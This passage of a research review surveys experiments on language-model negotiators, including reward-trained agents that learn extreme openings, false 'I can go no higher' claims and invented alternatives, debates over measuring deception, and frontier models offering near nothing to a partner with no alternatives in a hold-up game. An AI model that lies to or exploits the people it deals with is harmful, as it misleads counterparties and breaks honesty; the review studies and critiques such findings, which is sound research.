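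They then retrained the 2017 agent in six ways, combining two rewards with three training partners. One reward was simply the agent's own score, *x*. The other also penalised unequal outcomes: if the partner scored *y*, the agent's reward was

*x* − 0.75 × |*x* − *y*|

Each agent trained against either the imitation model, an agent already trained on the selfish reward, or one already trained on the fair reward. Any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and scored 0 for both sides, so an agent facing another stubborn agent had to compromise to score anything. Chawla and colleagues tested each of the six agents on about 100 people.

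| Reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |

The first row shows the standard 2017 recipe. Replacing its agreeable training partner with a selfish one halved the failures and raised the human partners' average score by about 1.5 points, even though the agent's reward still ignored its partner's score. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly across the six versions. A selfish agent can thus learn to compromise if its training partner is willing to hold out. The 2017 agent's stubbornness with people came at least partly from its training partner, so it is weaker evidence of how self-interested agents behave in general.

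So a high score against a simulated partner is weak evidence of how an agent would do against people, but researchers kept using such scores. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) compared its agents using a simulator trained to imitate the same human conversations. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), the partner is a language model, but it still doesn't learn while the agent does. The agent also no longer needs to simulate the rest of a conversation, because a second model learns from past conversations to predict how good an outcome each possible message will lead to.

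### Honesty in later language models

The 2017 agents learned English from 5,808 conversations, but general-purpose language models already know it, so researchers can train them on the game without any human examples. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 this way. They had two copies of the model play 500 games, retrained it on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Changing both sides together had led the 2017 agents away from human language, but this model could still negotiate with people afterwards. Its average score in games with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9.

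Nearly all of that improvement came from reaching more deals. At first the model often invented items or lost track of its own values, and it reached a deal with people in only 13.3% of games. After training, it reached one in 76.5%. In games that ended in a deal, more training did not raise its scores against people. How conversations were selected may partly explain this. Two untrained copies averaged 0.4 points, so almost any deal was above average, and early training rewarded reaching a deal much more than getting good terms.

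Liao and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-4, look for messages that misstated an item's value, proposed an impossible split, or contradicted what the players had just agreed. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6%. They contrast this with the 2017 study, which they say found that self-play increased lying. But that study reported no rate of lying, and Liao and colleagues' figure includes confusion as well as lies, and confusion was common in the untrained model. An opening demand for worthless books also wouldn't be counted, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the model feigned interest less.

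To detect feigned interest, researchers need to know what the partner comes to believe. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in the books-and-hats game and three other tasks. They used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is how much further from the truth those beliefs moved per message. A message can raise it without being false. For example, a demand for books that are worthless to the speaker would raise it if the listener came to think the speaker wanted them. Across the four tasks, belief misalignment matched human ratings of deception better than the four other measures they tried.

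The game looks more or less deceptive depending on the measure. It had the lowest average belief misalignment of the four tasks, but the highest score when a judge model counted deceptive messages. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that most models played the game badly, giving literal answers with little sustained strategy.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model to lie, to be honest about its preferences, or to maximise its utility "at all costs". Across the seven models with scores for every version, belief misalignment in this game averages 0.31 with no special instruction and 0.43 with each of the three instructions. Because the average is the same whether models were told to lie or to be honest, the measure can't be capturing deliberate deception alone. The researchers acknowledge that it can overstate deception when a listener reads too much into small cues.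 The scores are also rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the original scale includes negative values for listeners who moved closer to the truth, so a score of 0.31 doesn't necessarily mean that the listener was misled.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are also far weaker than those of late 2026. If they failed to deceive strategically because they played badly, as Abdulhai and colleagues suspect, we can't infer much from their low scores about what stronger models would do.

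### What the agents could not learn

Both players score 0 whenever a negotiation fails, so the 2017 agent had no better alternative than the people it outscored. Its lead therefore can't have come from exploiting partners with worse alternatives. The agent also couldn't have adjusted to its partner's alternative, because its six input numbers described only the items.

Letting one player keep some points when the talks fail would not be enough to teach an agent to use its partner's position. If the training partner is a model that imitates people whose alternative was always 0, its data contains no examples of anyone turning down 5 points because they could get 6 elsewhere. It would probably keep accepting poor deals, and an agent trained against it could make the same demands of every partner without losing anything. The agent can learn to treat partners with good and bad alternatives differently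 only if those with good alternatives walk away from poor deals.

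## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to bargain

Three studies from 2026 trained language models to bargain by rewarding them for the money they made. All three gave the buyer and the seller separate reservation prices, so an agent could do worse by agreeing than by leaving, which was impossible in the books-and-hats game. Two of the studies produced much tougher bargainers, and one of those two also reports that its agents became less honest. It is harder to tell whether any of the agents learned to exploit partners with poor alternatives.

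### Knowing the partner's alternative

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI negotiators learn to exploit partners with few alternatives. Two language models haggle over groceries such as rice or table salt, and each model's prompt says that it can always trade on the open market at its reservation price if the talks fail. If the buyer can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, the surplus is $1. In each round, both models send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they try again, for up to six rounds.

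The researchers also varied whether a model saw the other side's exact market price or only the range it came from. A seller who knows that the buyer would have to pay $2 elsewhere should, in theory, be able to take most of the surplus, for instance by refusing to go below $1.90.

Five models that were not trained to bargain, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did the opposite, and the better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus. Buyers got 58% to 70% when only the seller knew the other side's market price, and sellers got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew. When both knew, they split the surplus roughly evenly.

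Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an extreme price and the informed side conceding towards it. The informed side may also have made more moderate offers because of what it knew. A seller who knows the buyer's limit is $2 has little reason to ask for $2.50, while a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can bid 80 cents without realising that it's hopeless. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over several attributes. Models told about their partner's preferences described them accurately, but the informed side often got less in return for its concessions, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements.

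So these models had the information they would need to exploit a partner's position, and they mostly failed to profit from it.

### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. A failed negotiation scored 0, and a deal worse than the market scored below 0. The model played each scenario 16 times, and the training program ranked these attempts by profit. In some runs the model learned to buy and in others to sell, always against a fixed copy of the original model. The researchers gave the model its partner's market price but didn't give that price to the partner. They used two training algorithms: GRPO, which tightly limits how much one update can change the model, and CISPO, which limits this less.

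They then replayed identical scenarios with the trained and the untrained model. The trained buyer lowered the average price by about 0.45 of the surplus with either algorithm, which would be 45 cents on the rice. The trained seller raised it by 0.35 with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO, but its deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO.

Some tests hid the partner's alternative (its market price) from the trained side, which gives a hint of whether the trained side had learned to use that information. The buyer cut the price by 0.29 to 0.46 of the surplus when it knew the seller's market price, but by only 0.12 to 0.21 when it didn't. The seller raised the price by about the same amount either way (0.35 to 0.48 when it knew the buyer's market price, 0.33 to 0.49 when it didn't). So the buyer seems to have learned to use what it knew about the seller's alternative, while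 the seller seems to have mostly learned to ask every buyer for more. When the seller didn't know the buyer's market price, it earned less than before training, probably because its demands lost it too many deals.

This is suggestive at best, because knowing a partner's alternative doesn't mean that the alternative is bad. The study reports averages over many market prices, so it doesn't show whether the trained buyer demanded more from sellers whose market price was lower.

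### The buyer that paid more than the market price

After training with CISPO, the seller's average price was 1.025 on a scale where 0 is the seller's market price and 1 is the buyer's, so on average the buyer would have done better to buy on the market. Before the seller was trained, the buyer kept about 63% of the surplus.

The buyer had an alternative to this seller and was told so in its prompt, so this isn't a case of a seller exploiting a partner with no alternatives. A lack of alternatives would let the seller raise the price only up to the buyer's reservation price. Under the trading rule, the price is the midpoint of the two offers, and the bid must be at least as high as the ask. The price can therefore exceed the buyer's market price only if the buyer makes the mistake of bidding above it.

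A few very bad deals could have produced much of this average. The researchers dropped deals at more than five times the buyer's market price as malformed, but they kept the rest. They don't report the share of deals in which the buyer overpaid, which would be more informative.

The fixed partner helps explain how the seller learned to do this. The buyer was a small model with its extended reasoning switched off and its randomness set close to zero, so it tended to react to the same offers in the same way. It also never learned from overpaying, so training could keep reinforcing any sequence of asks that had drawn too high a bid. The researchers tested the seller against the same buyer, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger model or a person would overpay.

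Stronger models sometimes accept deals that are worse than leaving. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament that included negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer in these negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold below its own reservation price 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time, while o3 as the seller never did.

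Self-play did not solve the problem in experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, even though the partner learns too. They trained a single model to play both roles against itself, and it learned much less as a buyer than as a seller. Against untrained partners, it lowered the price by at most 0.12 of the surplus when buying and raised it by up to 0.27 when selling. When the trained model played both sides, the price usually moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed. In one version, the seller gained 0.15 of the surplus and the buyer lost 0.22, so the two together were worse off.

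The largest loss in total welfare was 0.14 of the surplus. The paper's main text gives this figure for self-play, but its appendix gives it for the trained seller facing an untrained buyer and lists a self-play loss of 0.08 in the same condition. Chawla and colleagues' agents had learned to compromise by training against a partner that held out, but a buyer that learns this little gives the seller much less reason to compromise.

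### Did the agents become less honest?

After each negotiation in which at least one side lacked information, GPT-5.2 read the conversation along with both true market prices and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies about one's limit, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet without misleading anyone. The trained buyer's score fell by about 0.35 in the condition it had trained in. The trained seller's fell by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The reward did not explicitly favor lying, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training on profit is enough to produce deception.

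Language models lie in this game even without training. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, when its market price was $1.32. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer made up a false alternative, telling a seller that most stores sold a six-pack of water for well under $4, though its own market price was $4.88. The lie didn't help much, since the buyer paid $4.10 and the seller kept 58% of the surplus.

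The paper's example of a trained agent is much less clear. A buyer and a seller haggle over 5 kg of salt, with market prices of $6.17 and $4.52 respectively. Before training, the buyer opened at its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After self-play training, the buyer opened at $5.50 and the seller at $7, and they settled at $6.50 in the second round, which was again more than the buyer would have paid on the market. The opening messages were bland pleasantries about a fair price both times, and only the offers had changed. Yet the judge gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained one a 0, the score for outright lying. Unless the trained seller lied in its second message, which the paper doesn't print, the judge was marking it down for its price.

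The scale makes this kind of mistake likely. It gives the top score to an agent that helps the other side against its own interest, which mixes honesty with generosity. An agent that bargains hard without saying anything false could therefore lose points. Untrained sellers also scored about 0.1 lower in some conditions when they faced a trained buyer, and untrained buyers scored up to 0.2 higher when they faced a trained seller. Part of any change in score must therefore come from how the conversation went.

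The drops of 0.35 to 0.72 are larger than these side effects, and with GRPO most of the buyer's drop remained when the researchers simplified the reward, so the trained agents' conduct probably did change. But the researchers report neither a comparison with human raters nor a count of false statements, so we don't know how much of the change was lying. They could test this by scripting a seller that makes the trained seller's offers with neutral messages. If the judge scored that seller just as low, the price would explain the drop.

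The paper concludes more broadly that profit and deception go together across models, but its results for the untrained models don't support this. All five earned about half the surplus, including Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lowest for honesty. But each model played against itself, so its average share over both roles had to be near one half, however honest it was.

### Opening low and claiming a false limit

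Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, didn't score honesty, but their main example contains a plainer lie. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to buy Amazon products from a fixed copy of itself. Their reward is "verifiable" in the sense that a program can calculate it from the final price, with no judge involved. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and the price is *p*, a deal that both can afford earns

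(*B* − *p*) / (*B* − *C*)

The buyer earned 0 if there was no deal. If it offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended and it lost 1 point. In some negotiations the budget was below the seller's cost, so the buyer's best option was to leave. Software also stopped the seller from going below cost.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations:

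- In rounds 0 to 12, it learned to open far below its budget, where the untrained model had opened close to it.
- In rounds 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers often walked away, and its deal rate reached its lowest point.
- In rounds 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and began closing deals again.
- In rounds 30 to 60, it lowered them once more, but this time about 90% of feasible negotiations still ended in a deal.

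Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to "advanced persuasion". They compare two negotiations over a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget was $56 in both. The untrained buyer offered $50, then revealed that its maximum was $56 and paid all of it. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and falsely said it could "go no higher" when it had another $26 to spend. The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and accepted.

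The lie seems to have worked here, but one conversation can't show how much the words mattered in general. The trained buyer may simply have learned how fast to raise its offers with this particular seller. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral ones.

Training raised the share of feasible negotiations in which the buyer reached a deal from 73% to 92%, and the share of the available gap it kept in those deals from 24% to 84%. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, reached as many deals as the trained buyer but kept only 44% of the gap. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, kept 37%. The trained buyer had an advantage in this comparison because it had practised against the seller used in the test.

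A fairer test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the trained buyer had not faced before. The trained buyer's average reward dropped from 0.77 to 0.41, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer also dropped, from 0.40 to 0.18, so the new seller was tougher for both. The trained buyer's average per completed deal is also given as 0.41, which is inconsistent because a quarter of its negotiations failed and should have lowered the overall average. If the per-deal figure is correct, the overall average would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

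Another test comes close to measuring whether the buyer takes advantage of a seller in need. The researchers told the seller to act desperate and beg for a better price. The trained buyer kept 70% of the gap per deal, less than the 84% it kept against an ordinary seller, so it apparently hadn't learned to press harder when a seller sounded desperate. However, only the seller's tone had changed, not its cost or what it would have if the talks failed. With a seller told to refuse almost everything, the buyer still closed 40% of deals, while none of the other models closed more than about 8%.

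### Training that made agents softer

Bergemann and colleagues also rewarded agents for their share of the surplus, but mostly got the opposite result. They first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. Imitation made the agents hold out for better terms, but reinforcement learning undid this.

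When the larger model acted as a seller against GPT-4.1, imitation cut its deal rate from 97% to 49%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99%. Its share of the surplus in completed deals started at 39%, rose much higher during training, and ended at 40%. Bergemann and colleagues explain that the model earned no reward for walking away, so training favoured closing the deal.

The explanation works for this seller. After imitation training, no seller's share of the surplus exceeded 68% in any price range. Half of this seller's negotiations failed, so it could have averaged at most about a third of the surplus, which is less than it got by closing nearly every deal at 40%.

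Reinforcement learning made the smaller model a worse buyer. After imitation training, it closed about 70% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and kept 41% of the surplus per deal, for an average of 28% across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20% per deal, so its average would have been lower even if it had closed every deal. The reward design may be partly responsible, because up to 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points were for well-formed commands and consistent offers.

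The reward also gave deals worse than no deal the same 0 for surplus as walking away, so it didn't discourage them. When no price could suit both sides, the smaller model as a seller made a bad deal with o3-mini, a model it hadn't trained against, in 4% of negotiations before training. The rate fell to 0.25% after imitation and rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' penalty had a much clearer effect, reducing the share of test negotiations in which their buyer exceeded its budget from about 10% before training to 0.1% afterwards.

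### What the rewards and partners taught

| Study | Reward for a deal | Reward for no deal | Reward for a deal worse than none | Training partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Share of the surplus | 0 | Below 0 | A fixed untrained copy, or itself |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of the gap between budget and cost | 0 | −1 for bidding over budget | A fixed untrained copy that can't sell below cost |
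| Bergemann and colleagues | Share of the surplus, plus points for valid and consistent moves | 0, plus the same points | 0, plus the same points | A fixed GPT-4.1 |

Several of the learned tactics follow from these choices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' seller could earn more than the whole surplus if the buyer overpaid, so training rewarded it for finding a buyer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues' buyer could not learn to profit from a seller's mistakes in the same way, because the software would not let the seller sell at a loss. Unlike the agreeable partner of 2017, their seller forced the buyer to moderate its demands by walking away from very low offers.

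None of the rewards directly penalized false statements. A fixed partner also can't learn that "I can go no higher" is often untrue, so the claim works equally well however often it is repeated. People who deal with the same buyer repeatedly, or a model that is also learning, might stop believing it. The training runs therefore show that lying can increase reward against a credulous partner that never learns, but not how long it would keep doing so against a partner that can learn.

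More extreme opening offers also appear in later studies. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six settings, and the share of its buyers that opened below their target price rose from 3% to 78%. Models may learn this easily by bargaining with other language models, since opening offers strongly influenced the untrained ones.

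*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to new partners. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell to fixed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini buyers, then tested them on a later GPT model and on Claude Sonnet 5. The contracts covered up to ten terms, so a seller could gain by finding trades that suited both sides. But when the two largest models were trained at the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the buyer's losses equalled about 90% of the seller's gains. At three times that rate, the buyer's losses equalled about half of the seller's gains, and the combined result for both sides was better.

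At ten times the rate, the smallest model's average score over both buyers still rose, but the gain came mainly from the GPT buyer, and 92% of the model's messages contained stray fragments of computer code. The average alone would not have shown how narrow the improvement was.

In this study, the trained seller was the side without a good alternative to a deal. It lost 0.3 points if the negotiation failed and nothing under even the worst possible contract, so in principle it should have accepted any terms rather than lose the deal. Most of the trained sellers took more from the buyer anyway. The buyers were fixed models with no reward of their own, and they had not been trained to exploit the seller's weak position.

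## Experiments that vary the partner's bargaining position

Two studies come close to testing whether an agent asks for more when its partner is weaker, with opposite results. In a simulated house sale, small language models mostly behaved the same way regardless of which side had the stronger bargaining position. In a game about custom equipment, two of the most capable models of 2026 offered almost nothing to a seller that had already spent its money and had no other customer.

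### A house sale with strong and weak parties

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could not accept less than $225,000 and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000, so they had $10,000 to divide. The same model played both sides. In the basic version, neither side had an advantage. People in an earlier experiment had settled at a median price of $230,000, which split the $10,000 evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000. With three of the four models, the seller often revealed its minimum early, against its instructions.

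The researchers then rewrote the prompts to give one or both parties a strong or weak bargaining position. A strong seller already had a serious buyer and was in no hurry. A weak seller wanted to get rid of the house during a recession. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had young children, a small apartment and no other house in mind. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars when the prompts also described the house and listed recent sales nearby.

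| Setting | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 235.0 | 225.0 | 232.5 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 235.0 | 225.0 | 232.5 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 235.0 | 225.0 | 230.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 233.8 | 225.0 | 230.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whichever party was stronger. With o4-mini, a strong buyer paid almost $9,000 more than a buyer facing a strong seller, although a stronger position should lower the price a buyer pays.

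Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored bargaining power, but their figures for GPT-4.1-mini don't quite fit this. Its median price was $230,000 whenever the buyer was strong, $232,500 when the buyer was neither strong nor weak, and $233,800 whenever the buyer was weak. The seller's position made no difference. The seller may have charged weak buyers more, or weak buyers may have given in sooner. When the researchers left out the description of the house and the nearby sales, the pattern disappeared, and the median was $225,000 in all six settings.

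The design makes exploitation hard to detect. Each prompt described only that side's own position, so a seller could take advantage of a buyer with no other options only if the buyer revealed this. The price limits also stayed the same throughout. The seller that wanted to sell "come what may" still had to refuse $224,000, and the seller with another interested buyer had the same minimum. With both reservation prices fixed, bargaining theory gives little reason to expect the price to change, except through time pressure. The paper also reports human results only for the basic version, so we don't know whether people would have responded better to the six settings.

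Some of the models invented alternatives. In the basic version, o4-mini did this 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. Each model took part in only 100 of these negotiations, so differences this small could be due to chance. Another model, GPT-4.1, labeled the negotiations, and its agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompts left out the facts about the house, perhaps because they had fewer true things to argue with. The paper doesn't report whether models lied more when their real alternatives were poor, or when their partner's were.

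All four models were small and cheap even by 2025 standards, so their failure to respond to a partner's weakness is little evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### How hold-up works

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on hold-up, where one party sinks money into something that is useful only with a particular partner.

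In one scenario, a vendor can sell a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium. The unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium and nothing to anyone else. For $8,000, the vendor can adapt it to fittings built into the aquarium's tank walls, which raises its value to $22,000. Adapting the unit adds $12,000 of value for $8,000, so the two parties together gain $4,000.

But the vendor has to pay for the adaptation before the two sides settle the price. Before spending the money, it would refuse to supply an adapted unit for less than $8,000. Once the $8,000 is spent, the vendor can't recover it by refusing to sell, and no other customer wants the unit, so its reservation price falls to zero. If the aquarium makes a final offer of $1,000, the vendor accepts, because it loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing. A vendor that expects this won't adapt the unit, and neither side gets the extra $4,000.

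Hold-up can occur even when the buyer isn't ruthless. If the aquarium always splits the unit's value evenly, the vendor gets $5,000 for a plain unit and $11,000 for an adapted one. Adapting the unit brings the vendor $6,000 more but costs $8,000, so it is profitable only if the vendor gets more than two thirds of the added value.

The parties can solve this by agreeing on an *option*, which gives the aquarium the right to buy at $15,000 after it has seen the unit. Agreeing on a higher price for an adapted unit wouldn't work, because in this game no court can verify whether the vendor adapted it. The aquarium will use the option on an adapted unit, worth $22,000 to it, but not on a plain one, worth $10,000. So the vendor adapts the unit and makes $7,000. The protection fails if the option is *renegotiable*, meaning the aquarium can turn it down and then make its own offer. It can then offer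 $1,000, as it would without a contract.

### Two frontier models in the hold-up game

The economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published an experiment in 2011 in which pairs of people played this game for money under different contracts. Yao and colleagues gave four of these versions to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and added a fifth in which the prompt mentioned $15,000 as a common but non-binding price for such units. They wrote 96 business scenarios and played each one in all five versions with three pairings, for a total of 1,440 games: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to itself. Each prompt stated all the payoffs and told the agent to maximise its own side's profit.

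| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | Agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer makes a final offer | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Buyer makes a final offer, with $15,000 mentioned as a common price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale goes through at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
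| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make its own final offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents' investments matched the predictions of game theory. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the ordinary option and in no others. With a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, since a seller who is sure of $15,000 has no reason to adapt the unit.

The agents differed most from people when there was a renegotiable option. This option raised human investment from 41.5% to 67.2%, even though the buyer could ignore it. Ordinary fairness doesn't easily explain the rise, because the buyer can set the price afterwards with or without the option. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute it to the contract acting as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Neither the renegotiable option nor the mention of $15,000 made any difference to the agents. One Opus seller reasoned that the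 buyer would gain more "by declining the option and offering about 0", and that adapting would therefore bring in nothing.

No seller adapted the unit when the buyer could set the price, so no buyer in the games faced a seller that had. In a separate test, the researchers told each buyer that the seller had adapted the unit and asked it for an offer. Every buyer offered either nothing or $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. In the half of the scenarios where the researchers had tripled all the amounts, buyers still offered no more than $1,000 for a unit worth $66,000.

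The sellers had predicted this. They expected adapting to raise their revenue by less than $300 on average when the buyer could set the price, compared with $15,000 with the ordinary option.

These offers show that strong models can take nearly everything from a partner with no alternatives. They don't show that the models take more from such a partner than from one with other options, because the seller had no other customer in any version of the game. Buyers offered just as little for plain units. Adding a second customer willing to pay $6,000 for the adapted unit would allow that comparison, since a buyer following the same logic would then have to offer about $6,000.

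The models paid more when they couldn't get a lower price, so their low offers weren't simply a habit. With the ordinary option, the same models paid $15,000 for an adapted unit because their only other choice was to go without.

To test whether the models bargained this way only because the prompt told them to maximise profit, Yao and colleagues removed that sentence and played another set of games under three of the contracts. No investment choice changed, and buyers still offered at most $1,000 for an adapted unit. The models may still have inferred the goal, since the prompts called them sales and procurement agents, and one of the two wordings described the payoffs as profit.

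The models might also have been repeating a textbook answer, since economists have written about hold-up for decades. To test this, the researchers ran 48 games in which the usual answer was wrong. They set the option price so low that the buyer would use the option even on a plain unit, which made adapting a waste of money. A seller that had merely learned that options protect investment would still have adapted, but none of the sellers did.

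The game is much simpler than a real business relationship, since the agents could not talk and each had only a few choices to make. The agents were told in their prompts that the parties would never meet again, which removes the main reason for a self-interested agent to avoid exploiting its partner. The evidence on how buyers treat a seller that has already invested comes from hypothetical questions, with no actual seller. Only two models played the main games, and Opus never played against itself.

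### When delay costs one side more

A party can be weak because it needs a deal soon, even if its alternatives are no worse than its partner's. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied the negotiators' patience and gave both sides nothing if the talks failed. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate wholesale contracts, in which a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low.

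Each prompt gave both sides' discount factors, the share of a profit's value that remains after each round of delay. They ranged from 0.9 for a patient side to 0.4 for a very impatient one.

The results moved in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. When the buyer was the patient side, theory predicted it would get about 91% of the surplus, and with the models it got 71%. When the seller was the patient side, theory predicted the buyer would get 13%, and it got 40%. The swing was about 31 percentage points instead of 78, or two fifths of the predicted size. In one of Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, people showed about half the predicted response to changes in no-deal payoffs. The games are too different for a close comparison, but both people and models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts.

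Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on how the surplus was divided. It accounts for 90% of the variation that their statistical model explains, but that model explains only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Much of the rest probably reflects differences between the companies' AI models, which the analysis left out. The buyer averaged 70% of the surplus when both sides used Alibaba's Qwen models and 40% when both used OpenAI's.

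We also can't tell from the shares which side was responsible. A patient seller may have pressed its advantage, or an impatient buyer may have conceded without pressure. Some evidence supports the first explanation. In negotiations between different companies' top models, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned the difference in patience, and its opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2's reasoning focused on fair splits and covering costs. The researchers could settle the question by checking whether Gemini's opening demand fell when it faced a more patient partner.

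Liang and Xu also calculated what a company would earn if it overstated its patience to both agents. For a seller whose true discount factor was 0.7, claiming 0.9 gave the best average result with seven of the nine models. This is close to claiming a false alternative, since either claim makes a party look better able to hold out. But the prompt presented the claim to both agents as a fact, and a real buyer could doubt it.

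### Why strong models pressed and small ones didn't

The house sale and the hold-up game differ in at least three ways that could explain their results: the strength of the models, how much each side knew about the other, and the form of the bargaining.

Yao and colleagues' own data suggest that a model's strength affects how fully it exploits a weak partner. In a separate set of tests, each model played a buyer that chose how much to invest and then made a final price offer to a computer program acting as the seller. The program got nothing without a deal and would accept any offer of at least $500. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always offered exactly $500. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than it needed to. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up $31,800.

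When the prompt stated that the program would accept any price of at least $500, Haiku stopped overpaying, and Luna's overpayment fell by about half. So the smaller models had overpaid a powerless seller at least partly because they had not inferred how little power it had. The models in the house sale were even older, and their prompts did not describe the partner's position.

However, being a strong model with more information doesn't seem to be enough to get the better deal. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations, even Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got the smaller share when only they knew the other side's market price. These models were slightly older than the ones in the hold-up game but far stronger than the ones in the house sale.

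The remaining difference is the form of the bargaining. In the hold-up game, the buyer names one price and the seller accepts or rejects it, so the buyer only has to work out the lowest price the seller would accept. In the house sale and the grocery negotiations, both sides make offers over several rounds. Extreme opening offers can pull the price towards them, and a model that knows its partner is weak still has to hold out when the partner pushes back.

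The supply-chain results fall in between. Both sides knew who was impatient and bargained over several rounds, but the outcome only partly reflected their relative patience. Free conversation seems to matter less. When Liang and Xu limited the agents to numerical offers, the overall split between buyers and sellers barely changed, although it shifted for some models.

No single experiment appears to have separated these explanations. Researchers could repeat the house sale with the models from the hold-up game, once with each side's weakness hidden and once with it disclosed. They could also let Opus and Sol talk freely before the seller decides whether to adapt. Yao and colleagues cite experiments with people in which promises and threats made hold-up less severe, and promises were more credible than threats. An agent buying the treatment unit could promise to pay a fair price. We don't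 know whether a seller's agent would rely on that promise, or whether the buyer would still pay the promised price once the seller had spent the $8,000.

### Making a partner dependent

A buyer that made such a promise intending to break it would be cultivating dependence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models do this under controlled conditions. Such an experiment would give the agent a way to reduce its partner's alternatives, such as an exclusivity clause or equipment that works only with the agent's own supplies. Researchers would compare how often the agent did so when it could set the price afterwards and when it couldn't. In the hold-up game, the seller makes itself dependent, and the buyer has no way to encourage this.

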